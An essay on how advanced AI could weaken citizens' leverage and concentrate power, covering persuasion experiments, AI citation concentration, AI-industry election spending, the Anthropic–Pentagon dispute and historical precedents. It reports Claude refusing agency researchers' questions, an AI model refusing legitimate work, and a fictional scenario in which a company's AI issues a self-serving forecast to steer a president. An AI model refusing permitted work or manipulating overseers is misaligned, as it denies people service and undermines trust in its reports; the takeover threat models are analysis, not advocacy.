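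Citizens got something in return for fighting in mass armies. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that fought the world wars with mass armies raised their top tax rates much more than countries that didn't. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. Governments could have raised the money for war from everybody, but Scheve and Stasavage argue that when the state forced poorer men to risk their lives, people thought it only fair that the rich should give up their money. Campaigners at the time called this the "conscription of wealth".

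If this is right, replacing soldiers with drones would weaken one of the best arguments voters have had for taxing the rich. There would also be no returning soldiers to demand pensions or housing.

The obvious objection is that democracies have already survived the end of conscription. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither became a dictatorship. Top tax rates later fell sharply in both countries, but there were many other reasons for this, including competition between countries for investment. Conscription doesn't create democracy either, since the Soviet Union conscripted millions of men without giving them a real vote.

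Britain and the United States stayed democratic after they ended conscription, which is a strong objection to the idea that democracy depends on mass armies. It is a weaker objection to the idea that democracy depends on governments needing people in general. Both governments still needed volunteers, and they needed workers, taxpayers and officials as much as ever. Citizens lost only one form of leverage, whereas the worry about AI is that they could lose several at about the same time.

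Ending conscription may also remove a check on coups. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to prevent Algerian independence. President Charles de Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the troops, and many conscripts heard it on their transistor radios and refused to follow the generals. The coup collapsed within days. Professional soldiers might have refused too, but conscripts had less reason to worry about their careers.

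### How far automation has gone by 2026

No large army has come close to replacing its soldiers. The war in Ukraine is the best test so far, because both sides adopted drones very quickly. By 2025, Ukraine was making millions of drones, and by most accounts they were causing the majority of casualties at the front. Yet Ukraine had lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024, and Russia was offering recruits bonuses worth many months of ordinary pay. Most drones still needed a pilot, and people had to hold the trenches, repair the machines and evacuate the wounded. Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia have brought back conscription since 2015.

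Controlling unarmed citizens is much easier than fighting another army, so governments may be able to police their populations without human officers long before they can fight wars without soldiers. A drone that Russian jamming would disable within ten minutes could follow a union organiser through a city all afternoon. However, the evidence from China shows only that police forces hire somewhat fewer people, and they still need officers to make arrests.

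Administrations are probably the easiest of the three to automate, because so much of their work is reading records and making decisions about them. This doesn't always require AI. From 2016, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare records with tax records and sent people demands for money they had supposedly been overpaid. It assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year, which was often false. Staff had previously checked such cases by hand, but the new system sent out demands with little human review, and the government claimed unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. Some officials objected, but their superiors ignored them. The government ended the scheme and repaid the money after recipients of the demands sued.

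## Influence over public opinion, elections and legislation

People whose work is no longer needed can still vote for a government that taxes the owners of AI systems, so elections may be the leverage that citizens keep longest. But voting protects people's interests only if they can find out what the candidates would do and the winners have a reason to do it. Groups that control AI systems could use them to change voters' minds or choose what voters read, and could spend their profits on candidates and lobbyists, all of which could weaken the vote even if elections are held and ballots are counted correctly.

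### Changing people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI, run by researchers from Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and several other universities. Each of 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

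The owner of a huge model would have only a modest advantage in persuasion. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small open-weight model at each step. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. Giving models personal information about the user added less than one point, so having a lot of personal data may help less with persuasion than many people fear.

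*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI model or a human, without being told which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten UK policies, typically for 14 minutes. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, debaters who had at least reached the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers with experience of around 10,000 conversations. The best of them could win £1,000.

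| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters did not clearly improve after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

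The faster AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, three times as many as the slowed-down version. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. A campaign therefore gains little by lying deliberately, though it also loses little if it carelessly makes false claims.

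Most of the effect had faded when the researchers went back to 2,782 participants in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up, so it deserves a bit less weight.

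AI can also get people to act. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI by 21p. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that talking with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the fact-heavy approach that changed opinions most produced the fewest signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A campaign might gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to vote than by trying to convert opponents.

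### From the laboratory to a campaign

The researchers paid people to take part in all these experiments. A real campaign has to find voters willing to spend a quarter of an hour with its chatbot, and most voters have little reason to do so. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning and concluded that chatbots probably weren't yet a substantial threat to democracy, because it is hard to expose enough voters to them.

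If a campaign gets 5% of voters into a conversation that moves each of them by 13 points, opinion across the whole electorate moves by 0.65 points (0.05 × 13). Ten months later, the shift would be about 0.1 points if the effect fades as it did in the follow-up. If an assistant that half of all voters already use moved each user by only 2 points, opinion across the electorate would move by a full point. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while hardly any message is tens of times more persuasive than average.

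Real messages also compete with each other. If a voter hears from both parties' chatbots, the two effects will partly cancel out. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) pooled 49 field experiments. Its best estimate of the effect of canvassing, phone calls and adverts on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Campaigns had more success in primaries, where candidates compete for one party's nomination and voters can't use party labels to choose.

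Even if every campaign had an AI company's best model, the company could still have influence because it decides which positions the model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could then gain power. For example, if a company let its model argue for lower taxes on data centres but not for higher ones, campaigners for higher taxes would have to rely on slower human volunteers or a rival's model.

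A company that runs an AI assistant could also influence people through repeated small nudges, since many people talk to an assistant every day. Nobody knows whether the effects of such nudges accumulate. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, estimated that measuring the cumulative effect of repeated exposure to partisan media would require an experiment with an unrealistic number of participants. The companies that run the assistants have records that might help answer the question, but outside researchers mostly don't have access to them.

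### Choosing what people read

An AI assistant can affect what voters know through the sources it uses, even when it doesn't argue for anything. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) measured whether AI systems direct people to fewer news outlets than those people already read. The study used Wikipedia and Wikidata to match 9,761 outlets with their owners, estimated visits to each outlet in 77 countries, and counted how often seven AI systems cited each one. Most of the evidence came from five of these systems, including ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results).

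Carragher used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared percentage shares, to compare the concentration of readers and citations. In a hypothetical country where five news sites have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of readers, the index for readers is 2,250. If an assistant gives the same sites 50%, 25%, 15%, 5% and 5% of its citations, the index for citations is 3,400, or about 1.5 times as high.

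In the typical country, the index was higher for citations than for readers for all five systems. The ratio of the two ranged from 1.23 for xAI's Grok to 2.08 for Google's Gemini. It was lower, at 1.11 to 1.79, when Carragher grouped outlets by owner, which was possible in at most 54 countries. The citations also didn't simply mirror readers' habits, since the most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries.

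In October 2026, a merger put the American news channels CBS News and CNN under one owner. By Carragher's measure, this raised concentration among US news owners by about 10%. If every visit that now comes from a search engine followed the citations in Google's AI Overviews instead, concentration would rise by 33%. This case is hypothetical, and readers click on only about one in twenty of the links that AI systems cite. Competition authorities review such mergers, but Carragher notes that no media regulator holds AI systems to account for their citations.

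A government that controls its press may also influence an AI assistant that a foreign company built and runs. When people wrote in their country's own language, AI systems cited its state-controlled media 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar readership. Russia and China account for most of this difference, and the systems showed no such preference when questions were in English.

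Carragher treats these results as hypotheses for later studies to test. Some extra concentration may be unavoidable because AI answers cite only a few sources. The largest set of citations also came mainly from questions in English. More concentrated citations need not leave voters worse informed, since someone whose assistant sends her to the BBC instead of a rumour site is probably better off.

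The greater danger is that an assistant's owner could change its selection of information for political reasons. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The change was clumsy, and users noticed it almost immediately. Users would be much less likely to notice if an assistant stopped citing one newspaper's reports on the assistant's owner.

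### Money in elections and lobbying

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the US midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network favouring light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to election filings in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First, a rival group which favours stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

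NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |

These figures came out before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a June primary.

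Leading the Future's win rate of 85%, against 59% for Public First, doesn't show that it spent its money better, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. The Bores race doesn't settle the question either. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but he might have won if neither group had spent anything.

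Steven Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) better isolates the effect of money by studying US House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Their personal appeal stayed roughly constant while their budgets changed. An extra $100,000 gained a candidate about a third of a percentage point of the vote at most. Spending may have more effect in a primary with little-known candidates, and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for this reason.

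Several expensive campaigns failed. Super PACs with links to the AI industry spent more than $4 million on the Republican Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won almost all the statewide races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Democrats did very well in general that year, so these defeats don't prove that voters were punishing the technology industry. But two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

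Donors can also gain a politician's gratitude without persuading voters about AI. A Leading the Future advert for Chris Gober, a candidate in Texas, called him a "Trump conservative" and didn't mention AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). But gratitude doesn't guarantee support. The network spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

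OpenAI's own staff also limited the spending. After the Bores race, many of them protested, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. The staff had leverage because OpenAI still needs its researchers.

Companies also lobby lawmakers directly. In their federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying and OpenAI $1.76 million, nearly seven times what OpenAI reported for 2023. Donations can help a lobbyist get a meeting. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman had a campaign group ask congressional offices for meetings. When the group mentioned that the attendees were donors, senior officials made themselves available at least three times as often.

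Access to lawmakers doesn't guarantee their votes, and the better-funded side often fails to change the law. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, mainly because existing policy was so hard to change. This favours an industry that grows quickly under few rules, since blocking new laws may be all it needs to do. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The difficulty of changing policy can also hurt the industry when it wants a new law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on state AI regulation that many technology companies had wanted.

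AI could also drown out genuine public comments to officials. In 2017, the US telecommunications regulator invited comments on its plan to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced 8.5 million of them, and one student who opposed repeal had used software to submit 7.7 million. Many were easy to spot because they repeated the same text. A language model could word each one differently, which would make fakes harder to detect and leave genuine comments with very little influence.

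### The printing press

The printing press brought a similar change to Europe. After Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, one workshop could produce more books than many scribes. Printers, readers and outsiders with something to say all gained. Martin Luther taught at a new university in a small German town, yet printers spread his attacks on the Catholic Church across Germany within weeks. The Church and the princes also used the press to print indulgences, laws and replies to Luther.

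Rulers soon tried to control printing. The archbishop of Mainz introduced censorship in the 1480s, and Rome published its first general list of forbidden books in 1559. In England, the Crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a near-monopoly on printing in 1557. Its members could search for illegal presses and destroy them, so the government was using established printers to police their competitors. Press licensing in England lasted, with interruptions, until 1695.

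Economists have since measured the effects of the printing press. Printers may have chosen cities that were already thriving, which would distort a simple comparison of cities with and without presses. To address this, Jeremiah Dittmar and Jared Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, since early printing spread outwards from there. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Dittmar found that cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), Rubin found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600.

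Dittmar and Skipper Seabold found in *New Media and Competition* (2019) that cities where more printers competed were more likely to write the Reformation into law. But censorship could work where authorities enforced it. Sascha Becker and colleagues report in *Freedom of the Press?* (2021) that the Catholic lists of forbidden authors reduced the printing of those authors' work and slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities.

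A printer banned by one ruler could often move to a town under another. Open-weight models offer a similar escape today, but only to people who can get enough chips. Early printers also had much less power over their readers than the owner of an AI assistant has over its users, because they couldn't see who was reading which page or change a pamphlet after selling it.

### How AI could strengthen voters

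AI may also make voters better informed. Some of the models that out-argued humans were also more accurate, and voters can ask an assistant to explain a tax proposal as many times as they like. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (Villaplana and Malý, 2026) presents free tools that gather public information about candidates, which is often scattered and hard to compare. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a US experiment in which a chatbot took on a party identity and a position on an issue. Conversations in which the chatbot defied people's expectations of its party reduced hostility between the two sides.

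AI can help groups find out what they agree on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues gave a model the opinions of small groups of British people and had it draft statements that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

*Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* uses Brazilian data from 2022 to build a "digital twin" of each voter, which could give that person's view on far more questions than anyone has time to study. This raises the moral question of whether a twin's approval could count as its owner's consent. It also raises a practical problem, because whoever runs the twins could alter millions of opinions at once.

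Small organisations may gain the most from cheap expertise. A tenants' association with a few pounds to spend could use AI to read its landlord's accounts, translate its leaflets into six languages and draft an objection to a planning application. The landlord already had lawyers and accountants, so the same tools help him less. But the association still has to reach the other tenants, often through an app owned by one of the largest technology companies.

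## Which groups could gain power: companies, governments and leading states

If citizens lose leverage, the main candidates to gain it are the head of an AI company, a head of government, the two working together, and a country whose economy outgrows all the others. Each would have to overcome different opponents, most of them powerful.

80,000 Hours describes three ways in which power could become extremely concentrated. A small group could use AI to seize a government or another institution. It could become rich enough to buy off or ignore existing institutions. Or most people could lose the ability to understand what is going on and to act together. Each makes the others easier. For example, a group that took over a large company would also get its money and its control over information. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which matters most.

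Even a successful coup would give a group control of only one government, and no government makes all the world's important decisions. No country has more than about a quarter of the world's income, and no company has even 1%.

### One author's estimates

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Most of this comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders alone account for only about 8%, largely because nonplus expects a government to notice when a domestic company is gaining too much power and to be able to step in.

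The estimates assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, arrives this century. They also assume that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A reader who gave the first assumption a 60% chance, and the second a 50% chance given the first, would put the chance of this outcome by these routes at about 7% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23). If alignment failed, the danger would be that nobody controlled the systems.

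The numbers are one person's judgement, and their ranges are wide. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Nothing like this has ever happened, so there is no track record to check them against. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, because it depends partly on whether governments can stop companies more easily than the reverse, and there is some evidence about that.

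### A company on its own

A company with technology far ahead of everyone else's would have the best chance of overpowering a state. No company had such a lead in June 2026. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another. She worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. By then, every army might depend on AI to defend against other armies' AI.

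80,000 Hours suggests that a company with a large enough lead might persuade others to give up power, or quickly build an armed force in secret, though it admits that this sounds like science fiction. Until then, the company's data centres would be at known locations and depend on electricity that others could cut off. Police could also jail its directors within a day, provided that they still obeyed the government.

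A company has ruled a large country before. *Techno-oligarchy*, an opinion column in Daily Sabah, compares Elon Musk's SpaceX with the East India Company, because armies now rely on SpaceX's satellites to communicate. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It was mainly a trading business until its army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, who had lost a war against the company, gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early nineteenth century the company had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

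In 1772 the East India Company ran out of money and asked for a government loan. In return, Parliament demanded some oversight of how the company governed, which gave it its first real hold over the company. An act of 1784 put the company's political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833, but let it keep governing. In 1857 much of the company's army in Bengal rebelled, and the next year the Crown took over its territory and troops, 93 years after it began collecting Bengal's taxes.

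The East India Company relied on Parliament for loans and for the renewal of its charter. An AI company that could fund itself would depend less on government. The East India Company's final crisis, the rebellion of 1857, began when its own soldiers turned against it, which an automated army might never do. When the British Crown took over from the company in 1858, Indians still did not govern themselves. A government that takes control of an AI company may likewise keep the company's power for itself.

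American railways are a more encouraging precedent. After a financial panic in 1893, companies that ran about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Bankers, above all J. P. Morgan, reorganised the failed companies and combined many of them. By 1906, seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track. A wheat farmer with only one railway nearby had to pay whatever it charged.

Congress created a regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887, but ten years later the Supreme Court ruled that it had no power to set rates. The government won a case in 1904, when the court broke up Northern Securities, a holding company that Morgan and his partners had used to combine three large railways. In 1906 Congress let the commission set maximum rates. The farmers and merchants who wanted cheaper freight could vote, and the railways couldn't escape regulation by moving their track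 to another country.

Data centres can't move either, and an AI crash could lead to similar mergers, with the strongest companies buying the chips of those that had borrowed too much. But the railway regulator got real power over rates only after 19 years, and AI companies might change beyond recognition in that time. Regulation can also suit the companies it covers. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railway managers had wanted federal rules to protect them from price wars.

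### A government against a company

In 2026 a dispute between the US government and Anthropic showed how much power each had over the other. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

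Both positions are reasonable. A missile manufacturer doesn't choose which lawful targets the air force hits, and voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. But the law may offer citizens little protection if it hasn't caught up with what AI can do, and companies are normally free to turn down work they think is dangerous.

On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This barred Anthropic's products from the department's contracts, including products that other contractors used in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

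Anthropic won the first case. In August, a federal judge in California found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge permanently blocked the designation. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system.

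On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in this case covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it can apply to a supplier that intends no harm. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent.

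The department's evidence included a case in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a real operation, and the majority found this concern reasonable.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The department had also skipped steps the law requires before excluding a supplier, but the majority called this a harmless error.

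The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, while the majority in Washington found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

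On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse Anthropic's request for a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case and Anthropic wins, the department can keep excluding the company, because the government needed to win only one of the two cases.

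The dispute supports the view that a government can act against a company at home. Hegseth needed no new law, and a court let the exclusion stand despite finding procedural mistakes. But the penalty was fairly mild, and Anthropic could afford to refuse. The contract was worth less than 1% of the annualised revenue Anthropic had reached by the end of March, although the ban could cost it more than that if defence contractors stopped using Claude altogether.

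Anthropic couldn't stop the department from buying a similar model elsewhere. If companies that set conditions lose their contracts, the department ends up with suppliers that set none. One supplier's terms are therefore weak protection against mass surveillance. A law against mass surveillance would bind the department whichever company's model it used.

### A government and a company together

When a president and an AI company work together, each loses its strongest opponent. The president can offer soldiers, legal authority and protection from investigators, and the company can offer chips and the best models. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that they could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and justify this by citing security or productivity.

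80,000 Hours describes a fictional, slower version of such an alliance. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security and analysis systems. When the president wants to block a merger that the company is planning, the council's AI forecasts an economic collapse, and he gives up. There is no coup, and officials still have formal control over the company, but they rely on its systems to know what is happening.

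The real US government has chosen a much looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

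Clayton's appointment doesn't make voluntary promises legally binding. He may still have influence, because companies know from the Anthropic case that the administration can hurt them in other ways. But this informal pressure makes companies answer to the president more than to Congress or the public, and the president can use it to get favours as easily as to improve safety.

The accord is weak evidence of the sort of alliance nonplus fears. Governments and industries often agree on voluntary standards, and NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic signed this one while still fighting the government in court.

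Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He would prefer some kind of joint oversight by several democratically elected governments, which he expects to take years to set up. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which quotes him, objects that a democratic process would begin by asking people whether they want such AI at all. Still, under joint oversight, a president and a company that wanted to abuse AI together would need foreign governments to cooperate.

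### A country that outgrows the others

An autocracy that won the AI race could leave the world's future to very few people, because its leaders already face few checks at home. China's highest political body, the Politburo Standing Committee, has only seven members. China is currently well behind, with between 5% and 15% of the world's AI computing power, depending on how one counts. It would have to catch up through faster construction, better methods or theft.

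Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues that a single country could outgrow the rest of the world. This is normally hard, because countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of world output, however fast they grow. Advanced AI could change this if it made larger economies grow faster. A country with more output could buy more chips and run more AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise its growth rate further.

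A simple example shows how a modest lead could become a decisive one. Suppose the world's output is 100, of which the leading country produces 25, three others produce 20 each, and a fifth produces 15. Each country's annual growth rate is 0.4% for every unit it produces, so the leader starts at 10% and the next three at 8%. A country that starts with output *Y* then has *Y*/(1 − 0.004*Yt*) after *t* years:

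| Years | Leader's output | Output of each country that began at 20 | Leader's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 25% |
| 5 | 50 | 33 | 29% |
| 8 | 125 | 56 | 39% |
| 9 | 250 | 71 | 50% |
| 9.5 | 500 | 83 | 64% |

Little seems to change for five years, but within another four the leader is producing more than everyone else combined. The formula gives infinite output in year ten, so growth would have to slow before then. Electricity, minerals and building sites might run short much earlier, and the others could then catch up.

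The example also assumes that each country learns only from its own discoveries, but discoveries are difficult to keep within a country. Although Britain restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, Samuel Slater memorized the designs and took them to America, where he helped build a cotton mill in Rhode Island in 1790. AI models are easier to copy than cotton mills, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

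Followers could also join forces. If the four smaller countries in the example pooled their chips and discoveries, they would count as one economy of 75 and start growing at 30% a year, three times as fast as the leader. The leader would have a strong reason to keep them apart, perhaps by offering one of them a private deal. Countries that expected to lose might threaten war or sabotage while they were still strong enough to be taken seriously, and nuclear weapons would make such threats hard to dismiss.

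A country could outgrow the rest of the world without a few people taking charge of it. If it were still a working democracy, its voters would share control, and the people who lost power would mainly be foreigners.

### Countries with little compute

Most countries can't compete for the lead in AI. Even the European Union, which has gone further than anyone else in regulating digital technology, depends heavily on foreign companies for its AI infrastructure (Social Europe, *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy*, 2026). It can fine an American company, but its hospitals and ministries may be using that company's models.

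Poorer countries are in a worse position. A call centre in Manila pays wages that the Philippines can tax and that workers spend in local shops. If a model in an American data centre takes over the calls, most of that money goes abroad. American voters could decide to tax the company that runs the model and share the proceeds, but the former call-centre workers have no vote in the United States.

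Mandiner's *A mesterséges intelligencia feletti kontroll dönti el, ki gyakorolja a hatalmat* (2026) summarises a report by two think tanks, Brookings and CEPS, which concludes that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for almost every country because the supply chain crosses so many borders. The report recommends "managed interdependence", in which governments try to improve the terms on which they depend on others. For example, a small country might keep enough chips at home to run its tax office and hospitals on open-weight models, and rent the rest of its computing power from two competing suppliers.

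A country needs something to offer if it wants to bargain for better terms. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-making machines and Taiwan has TSMC's factories, so larger countries have to take both seriously. Others can offer cheap electricity, land for data centres or a large market. A poor country with none of these has little to withhold except its vote in international bodies, though it could do better by negotiating together with its neighbours.

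### Why power might stay spread out

80,000 Hours also gives several reasons why power might not become so concentrated. AI might never cause an intelligence explosion, or the explosion might fizzle out and let slower developers catch up. Competition could keep giving ordinary people better models, which could make governments more transparent or help citizens decide more questions directly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, also considers the possibility that little happens after somebody builds AI as capable as people, because bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up.

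Developers might also come to rely less on expensive training and more on letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which 80,000 Hours thinks could bring more companies to the frontier. Newcomers would save on training but need more chips for every answer, so they would probably still depend on the hyperscalers, which own most of those chips.

A better reason for hope is that nearly all powerful people, including generals, judges, billionaires and the heads of other AI companies, would lose if one of their rivals took everything. Many have lawyers, money or troops they could use to resist. But they would have to notice the danger in time and trust one another enough to act. They might also stop once their own positions were safe, which would leave ordinary citizens no better off.

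Citizens sometimes gain when powerful groups compete for their support. In 1867, Britain's Conservative government roughly doubled the electorate while trying to outmanoeuvre the Liberals, giving many working men the vote. A president in conflict with an AI company might make similar offers to voters, as long as their votes could still decide who governed.

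## What earlier technological upheavals did to workers and citizens

New machines have changed the balance of power between workers, owners and rulers before. The best-documented case is the British Industrial Revolution, from roughly 1760 to 1840. Few British workers could vote then, and the law banned them from forming unions from 1799 to 1824. Their descendants had higher wages, legal unions and the vote. Whether people displaced by AI could expect similar gains depends on how British workers got theirs, and on whether they would have got them if employers had stopped needing workers.

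### Wages during the Industrial Revolution

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich while their workers lived in misery. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that Engels was largely right about his own time. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages, meaning what workers' pay could buy, rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

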